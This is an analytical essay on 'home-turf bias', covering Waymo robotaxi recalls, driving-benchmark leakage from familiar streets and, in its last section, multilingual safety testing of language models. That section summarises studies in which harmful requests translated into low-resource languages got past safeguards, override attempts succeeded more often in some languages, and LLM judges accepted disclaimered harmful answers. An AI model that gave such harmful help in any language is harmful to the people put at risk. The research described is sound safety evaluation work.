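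A flash-flood alert covers an area, but the depth of water on a particular block may depend on a dip in the road or a clogged drain. Forecasters also write alerts for drivers who can use their own judgement as well, by looking at the road ahead and turning round. Waymo's cars were known to lack that judgement, and the company needed the alerts to make up for it.

The recall may also have been too narrow. Waymo's report was about higher-speed roads, and the Atlanta car got stuck on a street in Midtown. If that street was slower, the restrictions might not have applied there even with a perfect forecast.

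By May 21 Waymo had paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, where it had not run since late April. It then paused service in Nashville too, and by May 27 it had resumed service in some of the six cities.

The incidents in San Antonio and Atlanta are different kinds of evidence, though they look alike. The weakness may have been hidden before April 20, but it was public by May 20. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated May 11, NHTSA told Waymo that its report lacked a final remedy and that it had to file an amended report. Home-turf bias could explain why Waymo was surprised in San Antonio. In Atlanta, the company already knew about the problem and misjudged how well it could keep the cars away from water.

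None of this establishes that the cars do worse in wet cities than a local driver would. To establish that, we would need to know how many flooded roads the cars encountered and how many they drove into, along with the same figures for human drivers. People make this mistake too. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reports that firefighters rescued two people from cars stuck in floodwater during a storm in San Francisco that November.

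### Construction zones in Phoenix

Waymo's robotaxis also make mistakes in the places they should know best, which suggests that unfamiliar cities are not the main problem. On April 11, 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a freeway construction zone, and Waymos there did so five more times on April 19. Road crews had planned the closures in advance. On May 18, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the company has its headquarters, drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes these events and Waymo's recall of 3,871 vehicles.

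Waymo said that in the Bay Area events the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It took the cars off freeways, and in June it updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. It also gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. Freeway rides resumed on June 25.

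The fix did not last. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and another three on November 9. A Waymo also drove briefly onto the shoulder of a freeway while trying to pass police who were slowing traffic. On November 11, California's DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply.

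There were at least 13 incidents in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18 and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The counts are similar, but without knowing how many construction zones the cars passed in each period, it is impossible to tell whether the June software helped. The incidents also came in clusters. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so one confusing layout can lead several of them to make the same mistake in a night, whereas human drivers would misread a closure sign in different ways. An engineer learns less from seven cars making the same mistake at one site than from seven mistakes at different sites.

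In November Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles for the closed-lane problem and again kept the cars off freeways while it worked on a remedy. Narrowing the ODD works better here than it did for floods, because a car can always tell from its map whether a route uses a freeway, but it cannot look up whether a street will be under water in twenty minutes. Waymo loses its freeway trips under this restriction, but the cars stay out of freeway construction zones.

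### Dark signals and school buses

In December 2025 a large power cut knocked out traffic signals in San Francisco, one of the cities Waymo knew best, and Waymos stalled across the city and blocked intersections. Waymo later explained that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and that these requests had piled up. A test with one car at one dark signal would probably not have revealed the problem, which arose because hundreds of cars needed help in the same hour.

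The school-bus failures at first seem like better evidence for home-turf bias, because many of the complaints came from Austin and Atlanta, two of Waymo's newer markets. Drivers in the US must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Waymos stopped, but some drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this behaviour to a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how Waymo's software predicts what other road users will do. Waymo's cars had long had a feature to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the older feature could then move the car out of the way.

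Waymo's monitoring caught the first known case on September 22, about a week after the release reached most of the fleet. Engineers found the cause in October and began sending out a fix on November 5. By November 17, when every car had the fix, Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles in every city where they ran. If this account is right, a school bus in Phoenix would have been in as much danger as one in Austin, and the cars' earlier good record with school buses came from different software.

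In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations under review came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. If so, the August release cannot be the whole explanation. The fix may have been incomplete, or there may have been a second cause all along, quite possibly one related to local streets or buses. Waymo could settle much of this by publishing, for each city, how many stopped school buses its cars met and how many they passed, before and after each release.

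### What counts as home

A city is too broad a unit for judging what Waymo's cars can handle. Each of these failures combined something familiar with something less familiar.

| Failure | Where | Familiar part | Less familiar part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving into floodwater | San Antonio, Atlanta | Rain | Water too deep to cross |
| Entering construction zones | Phoenix, Bay Area | The city | Closed freeway lanes |
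| Stalling in a power cut | San Francisco | The intersections | Signals out across the city |
| Passing school buses | Austin, Atlanta and elsewhere | School buses | New software for predicting other road users |

The freeway row fits the pattern better than Phoenix's age as a market suggests, because Waymo had offered freeway rides to the public only since November 2025. A car can have years of experience on a city's streets but only a few months on its freeways. A robotaxi's "home" is better understood as the combinations of conditions it has already driven in than as a city.

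This definition risks explaining anything, because after a failure someone can always describe the circumstances in enough detail to make them count as new. Waymo's other November recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Traffic officers are familiar, but losing sight of one halfway through a manoeuvre probably isn't. If every failure counts afterwards as an away failure, home-turf bias predicts nothing.

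To avoid this, someone has to settle what counts as familiar before looking at the failures. Waymo's logs would allow that. Unfamiliarity may well explain the construction failures if its cars had passed only a few dozen closed freeway lanes before April 2026, but not if they had passed thousands. The same count for flooded roads would show whether flooding was new to the software when it struck San Antonio. Without those counts, the flood case fits home-turf bias fairly well, but the freeway case is unclear. The school-bus case, according to Waymo, stems mainly from a software change.

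### What the crash comparison can show

Waymo responds by citing its overall record. Rivers reports the company's September 2026 figure that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if people crashed only half as often as Waymo assumes, its cars would still have 90% fewer serious crashes. For someone deciding whether to take a robotaxi across town on an ordinary day, this average is much more relevant than a car ending up in a creek.

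The average reduction in crashes is much less informative about rare conditions. Suppose that over some distance people have 100 serious crashes and Waymo's cars have 5. Suppose too that one mile in 100,000 is on a flooded road, where Waymo's cars crash at 1,000 times their usual rate. The floods raise Waymo's total from 5 to about 5.05, and the advertised reduction is still 95%. Whether the cars are worse than people in floods depends on how much people's crash rate rises there, which the average doesn't show. If it rises a hundredfold, the robotaxis are still twice as safe as people on flooded roads, but if it rises tenfold, they are five times as dangerous.

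Crash counts also leave out many of the failures above. They don't include the eleven closed-lane incidents in October and November, which involved no collisions or injuries, or a robotaxi that sits in an intersection during a power cut. The comparison that Waymo described to the Californian commission in January 2026 covers only surface streets, so a very good crash record there doesn't rule out an "imminent hazard" on freeways.

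Limiting the conditions in which the cars operate also affects the comparison with human drivers. When Waymo takes its cars off the road before a storm, people keep driving through it and having crashes. Unless the human crash figure excludes those hours, Waymo's cars look safer partly because they avoided the storm. Including those hours is fair if the goal is to measure how many people Waymo's cars injure, but the result is little evidence of how well they drive in a storm.

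Figures for individual cities would help, but they would be least useful for the newest ones. If people have one serious crash every 5 million miles, a fleet that drove no better would still have an 82% chance of completing its first million miles in a new city without one. An early record with no serious crashes in Houston or Nashville would therefore be weak evidence that the cars perform as well there as in earlier cities. Minor crashes and near misses happen more often, so data on them would be more informative.

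### Storms, snow and London

On the morning of November 18, 2026, a storm flooded streets across San Francisco. A Waymo stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few lanes still open, according to Barmann. Another pulled over about ten times on a trip across the city, and its passenger still hadn't arrived after an hour and a half. According to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026), Waymo had been tracking the storm for hours and had scaled back its service, but it did not stop rides across the Bay Area until shortly after 11 a.m., about 40 minutes after the car stopped on Oak Street.

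These cars stopped for the water, unlike the one in San Antonio, which floated into a creek. Waymo may have made them more cautious since April. The recall concerned fast roads, so they may also have always behaved this way on slower streets. Stopping is clearly better, but the robotaxi on Oak Street was blocking the lane that other drivers could see was shallowest.

St. Clair (2026) reports in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* that Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service on November 23 ahead of the next storm, with heavy rain and unusually high tides expected. Six months after NHTSA asked for a final remedy for floods, the company was still handling the worst storms by taking its cars off the road.

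Snow should be easier to exclude than flooding, because forecasters can usually predict a big snowfall and it covers a whole city at once. Excluding it matters little in Phoenix, but a service that stops whenever snow lies on the roads would lose much of the winter in Detroit, which The Next Web lists among Waymo's planned expansions for 2026. To run through a Detroit winter, Waymo would have to widen its ODD to include snow-covered roads, which its home cities almost never have.

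Waymo planned to start in London with a small test fleet and safety drivers across 100 square miles, and in May 2026 it still hoped to open a service there that year. Human drivers have been collecting data for Waymo in Tokyo since 2025. Wayve, a London company whose system learns from driving data and relies less on detailed maps, planned pilots in both cities for 2026. Wayve would therefore be testing in its home city and abroad, while both cities are foreign to Waymo. If the two companies published their failures by road type and weather, with the miles driven in each, the data would allow a comparison much like NIST's comparison of face recognition developers.

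## Driving models tested on streets they have already seen

When Waymo enters a new city, the roads, the weather and often the software change together, so it is hard to tell which caused a failure. Researchers who work with recorded drives have more control because they can train a driving model twice, changing only which streets are in its training data, and run both versions on the same scenes.

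### One street in two sets

Cars with cameras, and often lidar (a laser scanner), record many hours of driving in a few cities. Researchers divide the recordings into a training set for the model to learn from, a validation set for choosing between versions and a test set for the final score. Putting each recording in only one set keeps the test scenes out of training, but the same streets can still appear in both training and test data because the cars pass the same places repeatedly.

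Suppose researchers assign drives at random, with 74% going to training. If only one other drive passed the site of a test scene, there is a 74% chance the model trained there. If three others did, the chance is 98%.

Splitting by date has much the same effect. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found heavy overlap between training and test locations in nuScenes and Argoverse 2, which both split their recordings by time. The two datasets are commonly used for models that map the road around the car. On the original nuScenes split, *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) reports a mapping accuracy of 90.1 out of 100 inside the training area and 39.3 outside it, for maps covering 100 by 50 metres. The gap was modest for maps of 60 by 30 metres, probably because the car's sensors capture nearby road well enough that the model doesn't need to rely on memorised streets.

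Newer datasets are designed to avoid testing models on streets they have already seen. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces one that keeps test drives more than 50 metres from all other drives and withholds the maps of the test areas. A model can misplace a kerb on its map and still drive well, so mapping errors alone don't show that driving scores are too high.

### Four models, retrained

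In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) measured the effect on driving itself using NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for models that plan a path directly from sensor data. In its original split, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. Their new split cuts that share to 0.2% by assigning each district of Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore to only one set. All four cities still appear in every set, as do rare features such as roundabouts.

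The model sees one moment of a recorded drive and plans the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that plan while everyone else on the road repeats what they did in the recording. The score for the scene is:

no at-fault collision × stays on the drivable area × weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort

The first two terms multiply the rest, so a plan that leaves the road scores zero however smooth it is. On one narrow road in Pittsburgh, the retrained models planned a path a few decimetres to the left of the original models' path, and the score fell from 0.98 to 0. The benchmark averages these scores and multiplies by 100, and human drivers get 94.8.

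Poh and colleagues trained four models on each split and compared the two versions of each model on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The original version may have trained on other drives past the same spots, but the retrained version had not.

| Model | What it receives | Original split | Separate streets | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras and lidar | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 |
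| Latent TransFuser (LTF) | Cameras | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR | Cameras | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP | The car's own motion | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 |

Ego-MLP can't recognise a place, so the drop in its score shows roughly how much the change in training data lowers scores when memory of streets plays no part. A simpler experiment, testing each version only on its own split's test set, would have missed most of this. On those tests, LTF lost only 0.3 points and Ego-MLP gained 2.3, because the new test set has a different mix of cities and scenes.

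The best evidence that familiarity caused the drop comes from dividing the 7,941 scenes by whether an original training drive had passed the same place in the same direction. In scenes where one had, DiffusionDrive's original version beat the retrained version by 6.9 points. Elsewhere it led by 0.7, which is within the margin of error. DrivoR's original version led by 4.0 points in familiar places and 0.3 elsewhere. LTF's led by 5.0 points in familiar places and trailed by 2.8 elsewhere, but that reversal came from about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore. Training on a place helped DiffusionDrive almost as much as training on the test scene itself.

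The share of plans that scored zero about doubled, from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR. Someone comparing averages could easily miss this rise in complete failures, because DrivoR's average fell only from 93 to 90.

One of the scenes is a wide junction in Boston with no lane markings to show the way across. The training drives in the original split all take the same path through it, and the original versions of DiffusionDrive and LTF both planned that path and scored 0.90. The retrained LTF turned right instead, left the drivable area and scored zero. The retrained DiffusionDrive drifted left but still scored 0.84, so a model could cross this junction fairly well without having seen it before.

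The original models also drew roads that no camera could see. About 65% of the map area was out of view, but the original DiffusionDrive predicted roads there almost as accurately as in the visible part. The gap remained when Poh and colleagues removed LTF and DiffusionDrive's extra training in map drawing, which might have taught them to memorise places, and DrivoR never had that training.

DrivoR came first on both splits, followed by DiffusionDrive, LTF and Ego-MLP, but the gaps between them changed. DiffusionDrive's lead over LTF shrank from 6.4 points to 4.2, while DrivoR's lead over DiffusionDrive grew from 5.7 to 8.3. Someone using the original benchmark would still have picked the best of the four models. But these models' scores were far enough apart that their order was easy to get right, and two models a point apart could well swap places.

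Whether testing a model on streets from its training data gives a misleading score depends on where the car will drive. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* distinguishes retrieving a map of an area the developer has already covered from estimating a map of a new area. For a robotaxi that stays on streets its developer has recorded, the original split is the better guide (in the earlier notation, *t* is close to *d*). Even on those streets, a model that relies on memorized lanes could make errors after a road crew moves them.

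### The argument over Pittsburgh

In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) had earlier concluded that memorised locations were unlikely to explain high scores. They removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and tested the model there on NAVSIM's second version, which has a stricter scoring formula. The model's score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7.

Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with DiffusionDrive and LTF on the first version. Both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so memory of the city's streets can't explain the whole drop.

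The two experiments used different models and different scenes. The second version of NAVSIM adds computer-generated views from positions off the recorded path, where having memorized that path may help a model less. The scenes seem the more likely explanation, because DrivoR lost 9.1 points in the street-by-street comparison at Pittsburgh locations that its original version had trained on. Nobody has yet compared versions of DrivoR trained with and without Pittsburgh data on both kinds of scene.

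In their main experiment, Löwens and colleagues found a separate weakness in the benchmark. They disconnected DrivoR's cameras and gave the model stored data from earlier drives past the same spot. It could not see current traffic but still scored 91.1 on the first version of NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 with cameras. With neither cameras nor stored data, it scored 72.9.

Löwens and colleagues found that the planner could avoid hitting a car in front that it couldn't see because it drove cautiously and its own starting motion often indicated what to do next. If the human driver was already braking for a red light, the planner could just keep braking, and four seconds is too short for much else to happen. On Bench2Drive, a simulator with longer routes that start from a standstill, the version with memories completed 9.5% of routes without infractions, compared with 30.5% for the version with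 cameras.

Testing a model on streets that were not in its training data corrects the choice of test cases, but it does not change what counts as a failure. On a street it has never visited, a model can use its cameras to see where the road goes, pay little attention to the traffic and still get a good score over four seconds.

### From one country to another

Tests across countries have produced far larger drops. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested a detector that draws three-dimensional boxes around cars in lidar data. When trained on recordings from around Karlsruhe, it scored 11.9 out of 100 on the easiest cases in Waymo's American recordings, compared with 85.3 when trained on Waymo's data.

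Most of that loss came from differences in car size. At the time, the best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup truck about five metres long, while Germany's was the four-metre Volkswagen Golf. The German-trained detector found American cars but drew boxes of the wrong size, and a box counted as correct only if it overlapped closely with the true one. When the researchers gave each detected car its true size and changed nothing else, the score rose to 77.1, recovering about 65 of the 73 lost points.

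That correction could only diagnose the problem, since a real car wouldn't have the true sizes. But adjusting the German training data to match the average American car raised the score to 53.3, and using ten labelled American scenes raised it to 70.9. Much of the original drop came from one wrong assumption about car size, not a general inability to handle American roads, and a developer could have corrected it with car sales figures.

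Planning a route through traffic is harder to adapt. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a planner to imitate human drivers in Boston and ran it in a simulation of Singapore, where traffic keeps left. It reached its goal within nine seconds in 42% of runs, left the road in 36% and collided in about 4%. Most other failures were timeouts. Cars trained in Singapore kept left in Boston, and two of them met head-on.

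A planner trained to imitate Singaporean drivers, using the same number of scenarios, succeeded in only 55% of runs in Singapore, about 13 points more than the Boston planner's 42%. Most of the Boston planner's failures therefore had some cause other than a lack of local training, and the 42% alone would greatly overstate the evidence for home-turf bias. Wang and colleagues say that 3,200 scenarios were too few for imitation, which needs a lot of data.

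The adaptation method, NOMAD, needs no recordings of Singaporean drivers. It builds a simulator from the city's lane map, speed limits and rough traffic density, and fills it with copies of the Boston planner. Each copy gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Another penalty discourages the planner from straying far from the human driving habits it learned in Boston. After a billion steps of practice, the planner's success rate rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on which saved version the researchers chose. Realism, a score for how closely simulated driving resembles recorded human driving, rose from 0.680 to between 0.757 and 0.770.

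The same kind of practice in a simulated Boston helped much less in Singapore, so the local map mattered. But the success rate is a crude measure of driving. When the researchers converted real human drives into the simulator's coarse movements, those drives succeeded only 88% of the time. The adapted planner drove less realistically than those people and is surely not a better driver.

### A high overall score can hide the drop

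Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot-4K*, used footage from 63 countries and regions to test models that answer questions about driving videos. One test is called "leave-one-country-out", which normally means training on every country except one. The team instead trained the model on footage from China alone and tested it on footage from Europe, Japan and Korea, the United States and a group of other countries. In a second test, they trained the model on videos from countries that drive on the right and tested it on videos from countries that drive on the left.

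| Training | Test | Correct driving action | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed regions | Mixed regions | 29.5% | 65.4 |
| China only | Europe | 12.7% | 67.5 |
| China only | Japan and Korea | 12.8% | 67.2 |
| China only | United States | 11.7% | 68.5 |
| China only | Other countries | 12.7% | 70.3 |
| Right-hand traffic | Left-hand traffic | 11.0% | 68.6 |

The models tested in unfamiliar settings chose the right driving action, such as braking or turning left, less than half as often as the mixed-region model, yet their overall scores were higher. The action question makes up only 8% of the overall score, so a drop of 17 percentage points on it lowers the overall score by about 1.4 points. The China-only model gained more than that by predicting the car's path better.

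It is odd that a model with narrower training predicted paths better on foreign roads. The most likely reason is that the test videos differed in difficulty. The study has no result for the China-only model on Chinese videos, so it can't show how much of the drop in action accuracy came from the change of country. Other AI models also produced many of the labels, including the paths the team used to work out the correct actions.

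### Why left-hand traffic was easy for TerraZero

The best evidence against a large penalty for unfamiliar places comes from Applied Intuition, a company that makes software for automated vehicles. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained several planners in simulation, each on maps from different places, and tested them all in Singapore. A planner trained only on American maps scored 0.747 for realism, one whose training included Singapore scored 0.748, and one trained on Waymo's American maps scored 0.753. Each score rests on about 100 scenarios, too few to rank the planners on such small differences. But a planner that had learned a fixed rule of keeping right should have done far worse in Singapore, where traffic keeps left.

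Even a planner trained in only five invented towns averaged 0.720 across all the test locations, compared with 0.731 for the best planner. There was some sign of a home advantage on Waymo's own data, where the Waymo planner scored 0.745 and a planner trained on another dataset scored 0.713. But Wu and colleagues found no consistent home advantage, and results on a separate safety score were similar.

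The planner receives the nearby lanes as data, and their geometry includes the direction of traffic, so it doesn't work out the side of the road from camera images. During training it loses reward for driving against a lane's direction. A planner that learns to follow the lane will keep right in Las Vegas and left in Singapore without needing information about which country it is in. Singapore is therefore much less unfamiliar to this planner than it would be to one that relied on camera images.

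The training method probably helped too. TerraZero's planners learn by trial and error rather than by copying human drivers, so they don't pick up habits from American drivers. The simulator also varies the traffic, the size and handling of vehicles, and the rewards from one run to the next. Wu and colleagues credit this variation for the transfer to left-hand traffic, but their comparison didn't include a planner trained without it. The Boston planner in the NOMAD study learned from one city, began by imitating people, and had no separate penalty for driving against the lane. Any of these differences could explain why it transferred so much worse.

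TerraZero's simulation leaves out cameras and lidar and supplies the exact positions of lanes and vehicles. On a real street, something has to find the lanes first, which is one of the tasks the retrained models did badly. When Poh and colleagues took away familiar streets, the overlap between DiffusionDrive's predicted lane centre lines and the true ones fell from 0.34 to 0.12. A company can avoid much of this problem by mapping a city before its cars arrive, but it then has to keep the map up to date.

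Wu and colleagues have not tested the planner in a real vehicle, where tyre grip and suspension would also matter. Good scores in a simulated Singapore are also weak evidence about local driving manners, because the realism measure in both studies compares how vehicles move. Wang and colleagues note that it doesn't directly assess signalling, horn use or the gestures drivers use to let each other through.

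## Language-model safeguards outside English

English is the home setting of most safety research, so researchers can test for home-turf bias fairly directly by putting the same request to a language model in ten languages and comparing the answers. The comparison is imperfect because translation sometimes changes the request. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of nearly 300 publications on language-model safety, more than 90% of which ignored every language except English.

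Safeguards are the training and filters that developers use to stop a language model from giving harmful help. If they work only in English, the people most exposed are speakers of low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training and testing.

### The 79% result

In the best-known study, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) put 520 harmful requests to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in English and in machine translations into twelve other languages. They classified each answer as compliant, a refusal or unclear. GPT-4 complied with less than 1% of the English requests, and with 79% in low-resource languages.

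The 79% figure counts a request as a failure if GPT-4 complied in at least one of four languages. Individually, the rates were 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani, an average of 35%. The combined figure is the right one for judging the risk from someone who can try all four languages, while 53% is the relevant figure for someone who uses only Zulu. The combined rate was 22% for Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai and Hebrew, and 11% for Mandarin, Arabic, Italian and Hindi.

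Even a rise from less than 1% to 16% is large, and English tests alone would not have shown it. But the ranking of the four languages is misleading, because GPT-4 complied less often in Hmong than in Zulu largely due to its poor Hmong rather than a stronger safeguard. It refused only 5% of the Hmong requests, and two-thirds of its Hmong answers were unclear. Among the clear answers, 86% were harmful in Hmong and 76% in Zulu.

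*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that translating a prompt into a low-resource language no longer works well on its own as a jailbreak for the models tested, though poor machine translation can make safeguards look stronger than they are.

### Ten languages, graded by people

Government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom have since run a joint test with more careful translation. The results are in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes tested two open-weight models (ones that anyone can download), Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili.

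The study started with 699 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. A few were harmless. Native speakers translated the full set or checked machine translations of it, which produced more than 6,000 new prompts. People and an LLM judge both graded the answers as acceptable or not, and the human grade was final when they disagreed.

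Averaged across languages, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The institutes did not publish which model was which. Most languages scored lower than English, including Japanese and Mandarin, which both have plenty of digital text. But every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result, a much smaller gap than in 2023.

Whether a 10 to 15% difference is small depends on how rare failures are in English. If 88% of a model's English answers are acceptable and 76% of its Telugu answers are, the difference is 12 points, but Telugu speakers get unacceptable answers twice as often as English speakers.

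The averages also include some much weaker results. When prompts tried to override the model's instructions, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same kind of harm, so a claim that safeguards are weak in Swahili needs to name the model.

English did worse on privacy, with an acceptability rate about 8% below that of the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other. The English answers often opened with a warning and then gave the information anyway. One plausible explanation is that a model that is most fluent in English is also most useful in English, including to people with bad intentions.

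Some of this gap may be due to chance, though. The institutes graded a single run, with at most 148 privacy prompts per language. If all ten languages had a true rate of 80% and the answers were independent, the best of the nine other languages would still beat English by about five points on average, because it is the highest of nine results. That could explain much of the 8% but probably not all of the 14%.

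### A judge that works in English

Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most developers would like to use an LLM judge instead. In the joint test, the judge's grades differed from human grades on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin answers, compared with 5% or less of English answers.

A disagreement rate alone doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. The two kinds of mistake combine as follows:

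judge's failure rate = true failure rate − missed failures + false alarms

disagreement = missed failures + false alarms

Suppose that 15% of a model's English answers and 25% of its Japanese answers are really unacceptable, and that three-quarters of the judge's mistakes are missed failures. In English, with 4% disagreement, the judge misses 3% and wrongly flags 1%, so it reports a failure rate of 13%. In Japanese, with 18.9% disagreement, it misses 14.2% and wrongly flags 4.7%, so it reports 15.5%. A real gap of ten points shrinks to two and a half. The developer may have checked the judge carefully in English and found it accurate, and that check would be correct as far as it went. (Only the 18.9% is a real figure here.)

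The institutes' graders found that the judge's most common mistake was to accept answers that began with a warning or disclaimer and then gave harmful content. One prompt was about whether a lock of a named person's hair could be used for a DNA test. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but people rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to endorse the idea.

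Disagreements like that one are partly about what counts as a failure. Canada's reviewers, who graded the Cantonese answers, complained that the judge accepted answers that encouraged a harmful idea as long as they gave no detailed steps. The human graders were not entirely consistent either, and some changed their minds when they saw a prompt again.

The judge's mistakes also do not correspond closely to how much text a language has. Japanese had the highest disagreement rate of the ten languages, while Swahili was among the four with 5% or less. Differences in the mix of prompts make this comparison less reliable. Outside English, disagreements were most common on attempts to override instructions, and the Cantonese test did not include that category. Still, the figures show that a judge's accuracy in one language is poor evidence of its accuracy in another, even when both languages are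 well resourced.

### Separating the causes

When a model gives a harmful answer in Swahili, its safeguards may be weak in general, weak in Swahili, or fine in Swahili except on that request. A failure rate combines these possibilities. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) separates them with item response theory, a method exam boards use to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. Here the students are language models, the questions are harmful requests, and a safe answer counts as correct.

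For request *i*, model *j* and language *L*, the formula is:

P(safe) = σ( *α*<sub>i</sub> × [ (*θ*<sub>j</sub> + *δ*<sub>jL</sub>) − (*β*<sub>i</sub> + *γ*<sub>L</sub> + *τ*<sub>iL</sub>) ] )

- *θ*<sub>j</sub> is the model's general tendency to answer safely.
- *δ*<sub>jL</sub> adjusts this for the language. It is negative if the model is less safe in that language than its English results would suggest.
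- *β*<sub>i</sub> is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- *γ*<sub>L</sub> is the extra difficulty of the language for all models and requests.
- *τ*<sub>iL</sub> is the extra difficulty of this particular request in this particular language, once the other terms have done their part.
- *α*<sub>i</sub> is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) turns the result into a probability. If the model's safety equals the difficulty, *x* is 0 and the chance of a safe answer is 50%. For English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are all zero by definition.

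In an example with invented numbers, a model has *θ* = 1.5 and a request has *β* = 0 and *α* = 2. In English, the chance of a safe answer is σ(3), or 95%. Swahili adds a difficulty of *γ* = 0.2, and the model is a little weaker there, with *δ* = −0.3, so the chance falls to σ(2), or 88%. A second request is just as easy in English but has *τ* = 0.8 in Swahili, perhaps because of a bad translation, which lowers the chance of a safe answer in Swahili to σ(0.4), or 60%. Another model is identical in English but has *δ* = +0.3 in Swahili. Its chance of answering the first request safely in Swahili is σ(3.2), or 96%, slightly higher than in English.

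One answer isn't enough to tell these causes apart, because a *δ* of −1.1 and no *τ* would also give 60%. Patterns across many models and requests separate them. *δ* reflects one model doing badly on everything in Swahili, *τ* reflects every model doing badly on one Swahili request, and *γ* reflects every model doing badly on all Swahili requests.

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on 315 requests, each in ten languages. They ran each model at up to four settings for how random its answers are, which made 61 configurations. Every configuration answered every request ten times in each language, for a total of about 1.9 million answers.

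English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's model and two of the five of Anthropic's Claude. Across its 16 configurations, Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. OpenAI's models more often followed the expected pattern, doing worst in Swahili or Javanese.

Configurations of one model behave much alike, so the count of 22 out of 61 overstates the evidence. Counted by underlying model, the figure is six of 16, and four of those six are versions of Grok. DeepSeek's model failed on only about 3% of requests overall, so the order of languages by its failure rate depends on small differences. Still, the Grok result is large, and 22 of 53 configurations showed the same reversal on a second collection of requests.

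Grok could look safer in Bengali because it understands less Bengali, as GPT-4 did with Hmong. To check, the team had another language model review Grok's safe answers for signs of incomprehension. It found them in 2.2% of cases, and after correcting for these, Grok still did 6 to 9 percentage points worse on safety in English than in every low-resource language tested. This is good evidence that English is not always the safest language. A developer who tested Grok only in English would have underestimated its safety in the low-resource languages.

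Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, but a few translations were terrible. Native speakers checked 945 translations in Mandarin, Thai and Bengali and found notable problems in 11%. One translation turned a request about hot-wiring a car into a request about warming one. Badly translated requests had an average *τ* of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for well-translated ones. Someone who speaks the language therefore needs to check most of the extreme cases before they are attributed to the model.

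The estimates of *τ* also depend on some requests being equally hard in every language. Without such requests, the model can't distinguish a hard language from a collection of hard requests. The team picked the 40 requests whose results varied least and pushed their *τ* close to zero. In simulations, this worked well when some requests got harder in other languages and others got easier, but it did worse than picking requests at random when half got harder and none got easier. The English reversal also appears in the raw failure rates, so it doesn't depend on this step.

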